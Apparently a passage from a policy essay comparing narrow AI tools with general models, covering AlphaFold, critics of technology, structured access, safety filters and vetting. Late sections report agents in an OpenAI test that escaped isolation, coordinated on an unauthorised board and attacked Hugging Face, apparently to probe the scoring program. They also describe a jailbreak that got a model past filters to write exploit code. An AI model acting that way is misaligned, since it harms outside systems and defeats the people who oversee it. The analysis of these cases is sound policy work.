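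Branwen adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always choose only to answer questions, as the tool does, and it can do better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough experience to learn when not to act. The proof also doesn't show how large the advantage is, and it compares only success at the task, not harm done along the way. The gap may be modest for some abilities, since language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting a fixed body of text. Branwen himself calls reinforcement learning a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch.

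A legal limit on agency could preserve many of these advantages. Several of Branwen's examples take place entirely inside a computer, such as when a network selects which part of an image to process in more detail or which examples to train on next. AlphaGo's games against itself affected nobody. A law could permit all of this and still require a person's approval before a system spent money, sent a message or started a laboratory experiment. Karnofsky allowed for a similar arrangement, in which a tool could recommend collecting more data and explain why, and people could let it proceed without review in areas where its proposals had proved sound.

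How much an approval requirement slows work depends on the share of time that approval takes. If approval takes up a fraction *h* of each cycle of work, removing it can make the work at most 1/(1 − *h*) times as fast. In Branwen's example, a human overseer accounts for half of a trading program's delay, so removing the overseer would double its speed. But if an experiment runs for a week and a chemist spends an hour approving the next one, *h* is about 0.6%, and the laboratory would gain almost no speed by removing her. A limit on agency would therefore slow high-speed trading substantially but have little effect on much of medical research, at least at first. If robots cut the experiment to an hour, the chemist's approval would take up half the cycle.

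The approval may also become less useful. In chess tournaments that paired people with programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Branwen writes that by about 2007, victories increasingly came from the human players' mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click. Similarly, a chemist who can no longer judge the proposals she signs adds delay but little safety, so her employer will want to stop requiring her approval.

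Some of the people who most fear superintelligence agree with much of this. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AIs tend to act more like agents as developers train them to be more effective, and that developers also want agents because their customers do. Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the book, concludes that nobody should build superintelligence. This pressure towards agency is a reason to expect that a limit would mean giving up some benefits and would need enforcement. Both sides can accept that and still disagree about whether to have a limit.

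### Every program except one

In *The Coming War on General Computation*, a talk to a congress of hackers, the novelist and digital rights campaigner Cory Doctorow (2011) tried to explain why a kind of regulation that works for cars fails for computers. A legislature can ban hands-free phones in cars, because a car without one is still a car, but it cannot order a wheel that works for everyone except bank robbers. He argues that general-purpose computers are like wheels in this respect, although a spreadsheet or a game looks like a feature that the manufacturer could remove.

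A spreadsheet program uses the same basic instructions as other programs, such as adding, comparing and storing numbers, so any machine that can follow those instructions can run a spreadsheet, given enough time and memory. Computer scientists call a machine Turing complete if, with unlimited time and memory, it could carry out any procedure that a programmer can write down. A filter would struggle to catch every forbidden program, because a programmer can write the same program in endless ways. Henry Rice proved in the 1950s that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it computes some forbidden function.

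Manufacturers who want to sell a single-purpose appliance often sell a complete computer with added software that stops its owner from running other programs, which Doctorow calls a computer with spyware. Sony, for instance, put hidden software on six million music CDs to detect and block attempts to read the audio files.

The hospital's radiology assistant is much like one of Doctorow's appliances, because it contains a complete general-purpose model behind a restricted interface. The scan reader is more like the electric motor in a blender, which nobody expects to do other household jobs. His argument is therefore a reason to doubt restricted interfaces and, if anything, to prefer tools whose underlying models are also narrow.

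The comparison with computers applies less well to removing abilities from a general model. A computer can run a spreadsheet because the user supplies the program, while a model's abilities come mostly from its training. A developer who leaves virology out of the training data may end up with a model that is poor at virology, but no comparable omission would stop a computer from running one particular program. A user may still be able to get around the developer's omission by supplying the missing material.

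The comparison works better for basic skills than for specialised knowledge. A model needs to understand code to repair a security flaw, and the same understanding helps an attacker find one. Removing that understanding would be rather like removing addition from a computer. A model that can write and run programs can also use a general-purpose computer, so a developer who blocks it from doing a calculation directly would also have to stop it from writing a program to do it.

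Control is easier in one respect than it was for music and software. Doctorow had in mind machines in their owners' homes, while most people reach the leading AI models over the internet, where the developer can inspect every request. This is still the surveillance he warned about, but the developer doesn't have to take over the customer's computer. Copy protection failed partly because one expert could break it and distribute the result to everyone. A clerk who tricks the radiology assistant into giving tax advice hasn't unlocked it for every other hospital, and the vendor can repair the block. Publishing the model's weights would be much closer to what happened with copy protection.

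Doctorow also describes how software turned specialised devices into general ones. Regulators used to assume that a radio's properties were fixed at the factory, but a different program can turn a software-defined radio from a baby monitor into an air traffic control transmitter. Manufacturers often choose programmable parts because a mass-produced chip with new software is cheaper than a circuit designed for one job. Similarly, an AI vendor may find it cheaper to adapt a general-purpose model than to collect a million mammograms to train a specialised one. If so, a society that permitted only specialised scan readers would pay more for them, even if they worked just as well.

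### The price of refusing

The day Sanders and Casar announced their bill, Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, objected mainly to what Americans would lose. In ITIF's *Sanders Casar AI Ban Would Sacrifice American Innovation Competitiveness* (2026), he said that more capable AI could speed up medical breakthroughs and scientific research, raise productivity and lower costs for families. He argued that China would not stop, so the United States would give up its lead without removing the danger. Instead of the ban, he wanted safety research, testing and security work to continue alongside development.

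Castro's description of the bill as a sweeping ban on future advances fits only part of what Sanders wanted. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders called for a permanent ban on superintelligence and renewed his demand for a pause on advanced AI development. A pause would delay many better general-purpose models, while a ban on superintelligence alone would still allow improvement below the legal threshold. Castro does not separate the benefits narrow systems could deliver from those that would require general ones, so his statement cannot show how many of the promised benefits would be lost.

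He also contrasts benefits that are "already tangible" with dire risks that remain speculative. But the tangible benefits come from systems that already exist. ITIF's *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025) credits today's AI with breakthroughs in medicine, materials science and climate research. Both the added benefits and the dangers of superintelligence are predictions. Barnett treats them more consistently. He observes that most stories of AI causing extinction assume extraordinarily capable systems, which could do just as much good.

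Barnett also says that a decade without the medical advances AI could bring would lead to nearly a billion deaths. That is too high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes, or some 600 million in a decade, and AI would not prevent all of those deaths from the first day. But 600 million is a useful upper limit. If a decade's delay led to that many deaths, it would have to lower the probability of extinction by 7.5 percentage points to save as many lives, counting only the eight billion people alive today. Barnett would accept a one-year delay that lowered the probability by ten points, but not a ten-year delay that lowered it by one. He thinks delay would hardly lower the risk at all, and if Castro is right about China, a ban in one country would lower it even less.

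If narrow tools kept improving during the delay and saved a third of those 600 million people, the delay would cause 400 million deaths, and the break-even point would fall to five percentage points. Castro doesn't estimate that share, and Barnett's answer to Raveh suggests that his own estimate would be low.

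## The case that a tool cannot be taken without its social system

Barnett's example of the MRI scanner, which medicine could not have had without an industry for liquefying helium, raises a wider doubt about whether a society can adopt a narrow tool by itself. Several writers on technology argue that a society that adopts a tool also adopts much of the system around it. People often treat four of their claims as one. Jacques Ellul held that techniques form a connected whole, so their good and bad effects arrive together. Langdon Winner held that some technologies require a particular social order, while others are merely compatible with one. Andrew Selbst and four colleagues warned that a tool moved to a new setting behaves differently there and changes the setting. Critics of the AI industry point out that narrow and general systems share chips, data, staff and capital.

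AlphaFold is a useful test of all four claims. Supporters of narrow tools often cite it, and it came from a laboratory that was trying to build general AI.

### What went into AlphaFold

Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids in a protein for a few cents, but determining its shape in a laboratory routinely takes months, as Michael Nielsen (2023) explains in *How is AI impacting science?* Since the 1970s they have collected these shapes in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2, the version that became famous in 2020, on about 170,000 of the archive's shapes. The archive's American managers estimate that determining one costs about $100,000 on average, so determining those 170,000 again would cost about $17 billion.

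AlphaFold also searches public databases of gene sequences for proteins similar to the one it is given, such as versions of the same protein in other species. If two amino acids are far apart in the chain but tend to change together, they are probably close together in the folded protein. During training, the network also had to fill in amino acids that the engineers had hidden, much as a language model fills in missing words.

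Biologists also supplied a way to measure success, a contest called CASP. Every two years since 1994, modellers have tried to predict the shapes of proteins that experimenters are about to determine. On the hardest proteins, the winners typically scored between 30 and 50 out of 100 for most of the 2010s, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. Across all the proteins, its typical error in placing the main atoms of the chain was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), while the next-best entry's was 2.8.

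DeepMind brought money, people and methods to AlphaFold. Its founders set it up in 2010 to build general AI, and Google bought it in 2014. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019 alone, which few employers of protein scientists could have absorbed. Its 2021 paper on AlphaFold has 34 authors, including David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked on language and on the video game StarCraft. Much of AlphaFold's network relies on attention, an operation that Google researchers had used as the basis of a translation system in 2017.

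By DeepMind's account, training took a few weeks on 128 cores of Google-designed processors, roughly equivalent to 100 to 200 graphics processors. Renting 150 graphics processors for three weeks at $3 an hour each would cost about $227,000, excluding salaries and failed experiments.

### Good and bad effects together

Ellul, a French sociologist and lay theologian, used "technique" for every method that people have worked out rationally and consider the most efficient, including machines, forms of administration and ways of selling soap. In *The Technological Society*, which appeared in French in 1954, he argued that these methods depend on one another so closely that nobody can suppress the bad ones and keep the good. For example, he argued that police have to watch everybody if they want to be sure of catching criminals. He also thought that atomic research had to produce a bomb before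 it could produce a power station, because a bomb is much easier to make.

Ellul developed the argument in a paper for a conference that the editors of the Encyclopædia Britannica held in Santa Barbara in March 1962, according to *Confronting the Technological Society* in The New Atlantis. He returned to it in *Réflexions sur l'ambivalence du progrès technique* (1965). He argued that every technical advance brings losses as well as gains, raises more problems than it solves, and has effects that nobody foresaw. He also argued that nobody can separate its harmful effects from its useful ones. Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, later repeated this last claim, using medicine as his example. The political theorist Sean Fleming, in a 2021 study of Kaczynski's ideas, identified Ellul as one of his main sources.

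Ellul is probably right that every technique does some harm, and a reviewer of his later work for the Acton Institute, a religious think tank, found much of what he said almost a truism. But a society can accept this and still choose among tools and reduce the harm they do. In *The Technological Bluff* (1988), Ellul mocks a writer named Simon for reporting that the share of American water-quality observations with good drinking water rose from just over 40% in 1961 to about 60% in 1974. Ellul offers no competing figure. If Simon's figures are right, Americans kept their industry and reduced one of its bad effects.

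Ellul's bolder claim is that a society cannot take one technique without the others. But dependence between techniques often runs in only one direction. AlphaFold depends on crystallography, gene sequencing and computers, none of which depends on AlphaFold. A society that refuses a technique loses it and whatever was built on it, but keeps the techniques it was built from. AlphaFold 2 did not run on a general-purpose model, so a society without such models could still use it. Similarly, a hospital that gave up general-purpose models would lose a radiology assistant built on one but keep a scan reader built without one.

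Ellul's best reply would be that technologies often depend on each other, as steelworks and power stations do. A similar dependence is developing in AI, because engineers increasingly use general-purpose models to write the code for narrow systems. They could go back to writing all of it themselves, but they would work more slowly, and the change would get harder with every year they relied on the models.

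Ellul doubted that laws could do much about this. An essay in the International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* concludes that particular choices no longer matter much and that only a global change in habits or values would be enough. In *The Technological Bluff*, Ellul cites the nuclear non-proliferation treaties as an example of law that states rarely enforce. Yet about thirty countries run nuclear power stations, and only nine have bombs. Atomic research may have had to produce a bomb the first time, but most of the countries that later wanted nuclear electricity did not have to build one.

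### Orders that a technology requires

In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), Winner, an American political theorist, separated two ideas that Ellul's readers could easily confuse. The first is that a technology cannot work without a particular social order. His clearest example is the atom bomb, which a state must keep under a strict chain of command for as long as the bomb exists. Friedrich Engels had argued in the 1870s that a cotton mill also needs authority, because its workers must keep the steam engine's hours, whoever owns the mill. The second is that a technology suits one order better than another but does not require it. Supporters of solar power said it suited a decentralised democracy because households could run their own panels, but a large company can also run a solar farm in the desert.

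When a technology requires a particular social order, a society has to accept both or refuse both. The society has more choice when the technology is only compatible with that order, because it can adopt the technology and then argue separately about who should own and run it.

AlphaFold is compatible with more than one arrangement, since DeepMind has run closely related versions of it as a public good and as a private service. DeepMind published the code of AlphaFold 2 in 2021, and any university with suitable computers could run it. When the company announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, it kept the code to itself and let scientists use the system through a website, with a daily limit on predictions. Scientists complained, and that November DeepMind released the code for academic use.

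A tool that requires no particular social order can still transform a society. Winner describes a mechanical tomato harvester that researchers at the University of California developed from the late 1940s. Plant breeders produced tougher tomatoes that could survive the machine, which only large farms could afford. The number of tomato growers in the state fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and by the late 1970s about 32,000 jobs had disappeared. The harvester was a very narrow tool, so a society that allowed only narrow AI could still see changes on this scale.

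Winner's stronger idea may apply to the withholding itself. He took seriously a warning that a country that recycled plutonium might sacrifice civil liberties to prevent its theft. A government that tried to stop anyone from building general systems might need similar controls, such as registers of advanced chips, inspectors in data centres and hardware locks like those in Aguirre's plan. If these controls had to extend to universities and private homes as training became cheaper, people who dislike that much surveillance would have a good reason to reject the ban. The objection is much weaker against rationing, although somebody would still have to guard the weights.

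### A tool in a new setting

The legal scholar Selbst and his colleagues wrote *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (2019) for computer scientists trying to make software fair. Engineers simplify a problem by focusing on a program's inputs and outputs and ignoring what surrounds it. For a program that predicts whether a defendant will commit another crime, the input might be a criminal record and the output a score. But what happens to the defendant also depends on the judge, who may follow the score, ignore it or use it to justify a decision she has already made.

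"Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems" describes several mistakes, two of which matter here. In the portability trap, someone moves a program from the setting it was designed for to one where its assumptions fail. The Epic sepsis tool, which did much worse in hospitals than in validation, came close to this. In the ripple effect trap, designers overlook how people and institutions change their behaviour once the program is introduced.

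An early kind of scan reader had such effects. Many American clinics adopted software that marked suspicious places on mammograms, and Joshua Fenton and colleagues (2007) compared clinics before and after they installed it. The share of healthy women whom radiologists correctly cleared fell from 90.2% to 87.2%, or from about 98 false alarms per thousand healthy women to 128. Biopsies rose by nearly a fifth, while the increase in cancers detected was small enough to be chance. The software only marked images, and the extra biopsies came from how radiologists responded to the marks. Newer programs are more accurate, but a hospital would still have to find out how its own radiologists respond to them.

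AlphaFold has had milder effects of both kinds. Nielsen reports that it works well on some mutated proteins and badly on others, and that biologists treat a prediction as a starting point that can save months of work. Some now use its predictions to interpret laboratory data. Crystallographers need a good initial guess at a structure to work out the rest from their X-ray images, and AlphaFold has supplied guesses for difficult proteins where they had none. In a comparison of 904 human proteins, its predictions were usually more accurate than structures from nuclear magnetic resonance, an established laboratory method. Nielsen expects prediction and experiment to become harder to separate, so the tool may change what biologists accept as evidence.

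All of this applies to both narrow and general tools. A general-purpose model probably causes more such trouble, because people use it in thousands of untested settings.

### Chips, data, staff and capital

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, argues in *Artificial Power* (2025) that a few firms' control of data, computing infrastructure and capital gives them power well beyond the AI market, and that talk of AGI helps them keep it. David Widder, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker argued in 2024 that even open-weight models depend on this industry. People who download one still need computers to run it and usually work with programming frameworks that Meta and Google developed.

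These critics are mainly concerned with who holds power, but their observations also suggest an argument against withholding general AI, which is that spending on it pays for things narrow AI needs. Suppose a new chip costs $1 billion to design. If the manufacturer sells five million, the design adds $200 to the cost of each. If only the makers of narrow systems buy the chip, and they buy 100,000, the design adds $10,000. The makers of scan readers would then have to pay much more or use older chips.

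A system like AlphaFold could use older chips without much difficulty. Chipmakers also had other customers before chatbots. Nvidia, the main supplier, developed its graphics processors for video games, and in the financial year ending in January 2022 it still earned more from gaming than from data centres. Under Aguirre's plan, developers would keep today's general-purpose models and keep buying chips to run them, so the chip market would shrink much less than if they built only narrow systems.

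Sharing can also make an input scarcer. A processor that is training a chatbot cannot fold proteins at the same time, and an engineer whom a chatbot company hires at a very high salary is not available to work on sepsis. Refusing general systems would free some of these people and machines for narrow work. The shared-inputs argument is therefore strongest for work that only has to be done once for everyone, such as designing a chip or writing a programming framework, and weak for inputs that only one project can use at a time.

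Ellul would have put less weight on money. In *The Technological Bluff* he calls it simplistic to think capital is in command, and he cites Apple as a large company that technicians started with very little money. AlphaFold fits his view better than the leading general models do, because its final training run cost little compared with what DeepMind spent on its staff.

### AlphaFold without DeepMind

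It is fairly clear that a society without a laboratory like DeepMind could have copied AlphaFold. Academic researchers built OpenFold, a near-clone, and retrained it on random samples of the archive to see how much data it needed. With 10,000 structures it did about as well as with the full set, and with 1,000 it slightly outperformed DeepMind's first AlphaFold, of 2018. After DeepMind outlined its method at the end of 2020, David Baker's group at the University of Washington built RoseTTAFold without waiting for the details. RoseTTAFold approached AlphaFold's accuracy, and the two teams' papers appeared on the same day in July 2021.

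Copying a method is much easier than finding it, and both groups knew that the problem had a solution. But academics had also been working toward an approach like DeepMind's before DeepMind entered the contest. By 2017 Jinbo Xu, at a small research institute in Chicago, was using a deep neural network to predict which amino acids touch, and the first AlphaFold built on work of this kind.

The Protein Data Bank held 10,000 structures by about 1999, so OpenFold's results also suggest that a shortage of known structures probably did not hold biologists back for the next twenty years. However, the first 10,000 may have been less varied than a random sample of the later archive, and far fewer gene sequences were available then. Biologists lacked suitable network designs, fast chips and teams of engineers who could work on one problem for years. Game companies were paying for better chips anyway,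 and the attention mechanism became prominent through translation, a single application. DeepMind's particular contribution was to bring the people, money and methods together.

A society without such a laboratory would therefore probably have got something like AlphaFold, but later. The evidence does not show whether the delay would have been a few years or more than a decade. AlphaFold's origin also does not show that such a tool requires general capability, because DeepMind had not built a general AI when it made AlphaFold. At most, its history shows that the ambition to build one attracted useful people and money. A law that prohibited general AI itself might reduce that ambition without removing the skills.

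The next AlphaFold may be harder to separate from general AI. Nielsen expects large models trained on text, images, genetic data and much else to gradually start outperforming specialised systems, although he calls this a story and an intuition. If he is right, a society that refused general models would also miss out on the better protein predictor.

### Redesign

The philosopher Andrew Feenberg accepts that technologies embody social arrangements but denies that a society has to adopt them unchanged. He argues that several designs usually meet the engineering requirements, and that the interests of those in power help decide which one becomes standard. He calls the result a technical code. Some early factories had machines built at a height that suited children. While children worked there, this looked like an ordinary technical specification, but after the law removed the children, manufacturers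 built the machines for adults. Early nineteenth-century steamboat boilers killed thousands of Americans before Congress imposed effective safety rules, and boilermakers then built safer ones.

Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker made a related argument about the bicycle in 1984. The high-wheeled model suited athletic young men who wanted speed and some danger, but many women and older riders considered it unsafe. Several designs competed for years before the low-wheeled bicycle with a chain became standard.

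This suggests that a government could assemble AlphaFold's ingredients differently. It could fund a laboratory that worked only on biology, rent chips for it and set up contests like CASP for other problems. The public already paid for much of the data AlphaFold learned from. The hard part would be attracting engineers as good as DeepMind's, some of whom joined because they wanted to build general AI.

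Ellul doubted that the public could influence such decisions. In *The Technological Bluff* he describes technical experts as a new aristocracy with its own language. They tell politicians, "Here is the solution. There is no other," and let everyone else play with lesser techniques. Feenberg answers that outsiders have sometimes won. American AIDS patients, for example, forced doctors and regulators to change how they ran drug trials and who could get experimental treatments.

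The two also disagreed about Minitel, a network of small terminals that the French telephone service gave to millions of households in the 1980s. Ellul complained that some technocrats saw people's obscene conversations on the terminals as a sign of freedom. Feenberg saw Minitel as evidence that users could redesign a technology, because its planners had intended it mainly for looking up information and users made it a way to talk to one another.

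Minitel is encouraging for those who want more public influence over technology, but it is a bad precedent for restricted interfaces. The planners supplied a limited service on equipment that could do more, and the public discovered what else it could do. Feenberg shows that people can change a design, and some will want to remove its limits.

### What counts against withholding

Selbst's argument, Winner's harvester example and Ellul's point that every advance involves some loss all concern the social harms of applications. They are reasons for a hospital to test a scan reader on its own patients and to watch what its radiologists do with the results, but not reasons to accept a general-purpose model as well.

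Winner's idea of a required order counts against a ban on building general systems if enforcement would need more surveillance than people would accept. The cost of shared inputs also counts against a ban, since developers of narrow systems would have to pay for more of their own chips and software. But under rationing, or a law that only forbids certain uses, developers would still make general models and pay most of the shared costs.

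Ellul's claim that a tool cannot be separated from its social system is most convincing for products that already run on general models. If a society withheld those models, the vendor of the hospital's radiology assistant would have to replace it with a program that only reads scans. AlphaFold's successors could continue with public data, rented chips and a smaller industry behind them.

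## The case for building general models and limiting access or use

Even if developers keep building general models, a society can limit who may use them or what anyone may do with them. The leading developers favour limits on access. People who expect AI to resemble earlier technologies tend to prefer limits on use, as do those who think existing law is nearly enough.

Both approaches start from the fact that the same ability often does both good and harm. A Persuasion article opposing a ban on superintelligence notes that an AI able to design a deadly virus might also help develop a vaccine against it. The article recommends that governments set standards and test the more powerful systems, but let development continue.

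### Lending the tool and keeping the weights

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) gave the first approach its name. AI researchers were then debating which models and code to publish, and Toby Shevlane, who was at Oxford, thought that partial publication rarely works. For example, Microsoft researchers had released a chatbot called DialoGPT without the last piece of code needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Users could not generate any replies unless they found a substitute for the missing code online, which gave them the complete chatbot.

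A model's weights are a file that people can copy, alter, or run on a suitable computer. Shevlane proposed that developers keep this file on their own servers and let people use the model over the internet, within limits the developer sets. The developer can then monitor requests, cut off users who break the rules, and withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

Structured access needs two sorts of control. Use controls determine who may use the system and for what. To stop a model from diagnosing patients, for example, a developer could leave medical text out of the training data or turn away customers who want diagnoses. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from retraining the model to remove those limits, or from building a copy without them. The first step is to keep the weights secret, but the developer may also have to limit the number of queries, because a rival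 can train a new model on the old one's answers.

Shevlane also described how to make a narrow product out of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020. A programmer could turn it into a mathematics tutor by placing each pupil's question after a few sample exchanges, including one in which the tutor declined to answer a question about American politics. GPT-3 might then continue the pattern. This is one of the weakest ways to restrict a model, since only a few lines of text separate the pupil from all of its capabilities. But OpenAI could see the text the programmer sent, so it could notice if the tutor was turning into a general chatbot.

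### One model under two names

Anthropic announced its restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important systems would use the model to find and fix flaws in their own software. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that would have let an attacker crash any machine running the system just by connecting to it. Anthropic attributes the model's skill at finding such flaws to its general strength in coding and reasoning, so the skill is hard to remove separately.

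On 9 June Anthropic released the next version under two names, Claude Fable 5 for the public and Claude Mythos 5 for approved organisations. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the underlying model is the same. Anthropic did the same with the September versions, which it describes as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards" in a statement quoted in Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

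Training, filters and vetting each withhold something different. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, which leaves the models' knowledge in place. They can also leave a skill out of training, which may withhold part of the ability itself. Anthropic deliberately kept cybersecurity tasks out of the training of Claude Opus 5, another of its public models, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Debuts Another Opus*.

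The filters, called classifiers, are smaller AI systems that check requests and answers during a conversation. When one flags a request to Fable about cyberattacks, biology or chemistry, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. The filter withholds Fable's answer but doesn't remove the ability from its weights.

A stricter filter blocks more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. Suppose that 100 requests in a million are harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly blocks 2% of the rest. It will stop 99 harmful requests and block about 20,000 harmless ones, or about 200 for every harmful request it stops. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, more than in any earlier release, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

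Most customers seldom noticed the handovers to the weaker model. According to early figures that Anthropic gave to Fortune (2026), at least 95% of Fable sessions ran without one. Those who did notice complained, and Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Anthropic promised 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions with version 5.1, and about 60% fewer on cybersecurity for some users.

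Anthropic vets applicants for the model with lighter filters through its *Cyber Verification Program*, which has offered three tiers since October: Defense, Red Team and Specialized Access. Individuals can apply only for Defense, and Anthropic reviews every new applicant for Specialized Access with the US government. It may reject organisations whose identity it cannot confirm, or those in countries where they could be forced to hand over their access. It is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve armies, intelligence agencies or the police.

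A hospital could therefore use Fable to write a program for its staff rota or to patch a known flaw in its own software. If its technicians wanted to prove that an attacker could take over an infusion pump, the filters might stop them, and the hospital would have to apply for access. It could not buy a finished product built on this access from another approved company, because Anthropic is not yet considering applications to sell such products, even ones whose customers could neither direct the model nor see its raw output. This suggests the company currently trusts vetted people more than restricted interfaces.

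OpenAI similarly restricts what the public can do with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra, released on 3 September, is its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026), the public version will review and patch code but refuses to write working demonstrations of attacks. A small group of testers has broader access, and OpenAI plans to admit other defenders through a programme called Daybreak.

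OpenAI had already used identity checks and tiered access for earlier models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders*, the company argues that checking users' identities and monitoring their activity deters misuse better than a blanket refusal, which a skilled attacker may get around and which is more likely to make an honest researcher give up.

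### Eighteen days without Fable

The first serious dispute over this arrangement came three days after Fable's launch. Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 past its filters, and used it to make the model identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived and even if they worked for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality at once, so it switched off both models for everyone. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* notes that the administration had never before ordered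 a company to restrict one of its models.

Anthropic complied but objected. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the danger. The company later reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model from China. If so, the order did not stop anyone from getting the ability that had prompted it. Anthropic had an interest in this finding, but anyone with access to those models and the Amazon report could check it.

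The government eased its restrictions in stages. It first let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to over 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). On 30 June, it lifted the controls on Fable 5, 18 days after the model's withdrawal (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

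Even a very good filter may not stop someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Real attempts are not independent, and a developer can ban a user long before the hundredth. But banning users this way requires monitoring them, and Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable data for 30 days. The company does not expect to make any model immune to jailbreaks, but it tries to make them hard to find and to limit what each one unlocks.

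The episode is good evidence that controlled access can be revoked. Anthropic withdrew a model from the public on the evening the order arrived, which no government could have achieved if the weights had been published. The episode is weaker evidence that officials will use this power well, because they shut out millions of people who had done nothing wrong, including people defending the systems the order was meant to protect.

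### Regulating what people do

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, would put most of the effort elsewhere. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published in their newsletter AI Snake Oil in 2025, they distinguish new methods, such as large language models, from the applications companies build with them and people's decisions to adopt those applications. These develop at different speeds. A laboratory can produce a better model in months, but a hospital may need years to find a use for it, test it, train staff and rearrange their work.

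A review of about 50 uses of software to predict people's behaviour, such as which defendants might reoffend, found that most still relied on statistical techniques several decades old. Even the fast adoption of chatbots looks slower when measured by time spent using them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but so infrequently that it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

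If most of AI's effects come through adoption, governments will usually have time to regulate the uses that matter. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, American regulators introduced circuit breakers that stop trading when prices move too sharply. They did not need to limit what trading programs could calculate. Similarly, a regulator could hold the hospital's scan reader, its radiology assistant and an unrestricted general model to the same accuracy standard for reading mammograms.

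The other half of their policy is resilience, which means helping society withstand and recover from harm, whatever system causes it. Their example is phishing, in which a criminal emails someone to trick them into revealing a password. A model asked to write a persuasive marketing email has no way to check whether the sender is a criminal, but the mail system that delivers it can check the sender and the link, no matter which model wrote the email.

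This reasoning applies well to hospitals but much less well to attackers. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe come partly from safety rules and slow-changing organisations, neither of which slows down a criminal working alone. He can use a new model the day it appears, while the hospital he attacks waits for a maintenance window to update its systems. Even in medicine, the delays let some bad products through. Epic's sepsis tool reached hospitals before anyone discovered how many cases it missed.

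Some critics of a ban want almost no new laws. In an opinion piece for the conservative website Townhall, Sam Raus argues that if an AI system commits fraud, hacks a network or violates privacy, the authorities should enforce existing laws, and legislators could fill any gaps with narrow amendments. He thinks legislators should focus on what AI does rather than how intelligent it is.

Existing law is probably enough for a thief who uses Fable to write a fraudulent invoice, because the thief can be prosecuted. It works less well when an autonomous system does something nobody asked for. The main American hacking statute punishes people who intentionally enter a computer without permission, and in that case there may be no such person. The victim could still sue the developer for negligence, but would have to prove carelessness, which is difficult if outsiders know little about the developer's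 precautions. Punishment after the event is also of limited use when the harm is very large, because a developer that might be able to pay for a billion dollars of damage could not pay for a pandemic it had helped to start.

### A capability that never left the laboratory

In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any customer asking them to. OpenAI was testing their ability to attack computer systems and had meant to keep them isolated from one another and the outside world. METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined the attack. METR concluded that their main aim seemed to be to find out how the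 test's scoring program worked.

Access limits had no bearing on this attack because the user was the developer. Vetting and filters are meant to stop dangerous people from using a model and the public from getting dangerous answers. The attack also happened before there was any application or adoption to regulate. A company that withholds a capability from every customer still has it internally, and has to switch off some of its safeguards to find out what the model can do.

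Supporters of rationing can reply that the failure was in isolation, which engineers know how to improve. They can add that without the test, OpenAI would have learned about this behaviour later and with worse consequences. Narayanan and Kapoor could count a developer's internal tests as a use, so that a law on uses would require secure test environments and outside inspection. Both replies are reasonable, but they mean regulating mainly the developer's own staff and computers, which a rule about customers does not cover.

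How much the replies achieve depends on whether people can keep monitoring systems as they get better at this kind of work. Campus Technology describes Astra as better aligned overall than its predecessors, but harder to monitor through its written reasoning under some adversarial conditions. People who mainly fear criminals and hostile states can reasonably prefer rationing to a ban, but those who mainly fear that developers will lose control of their systems have much less reason to, because rationing leaves the most capable systems running in the place where the break-in began.

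### How much time rationing buys

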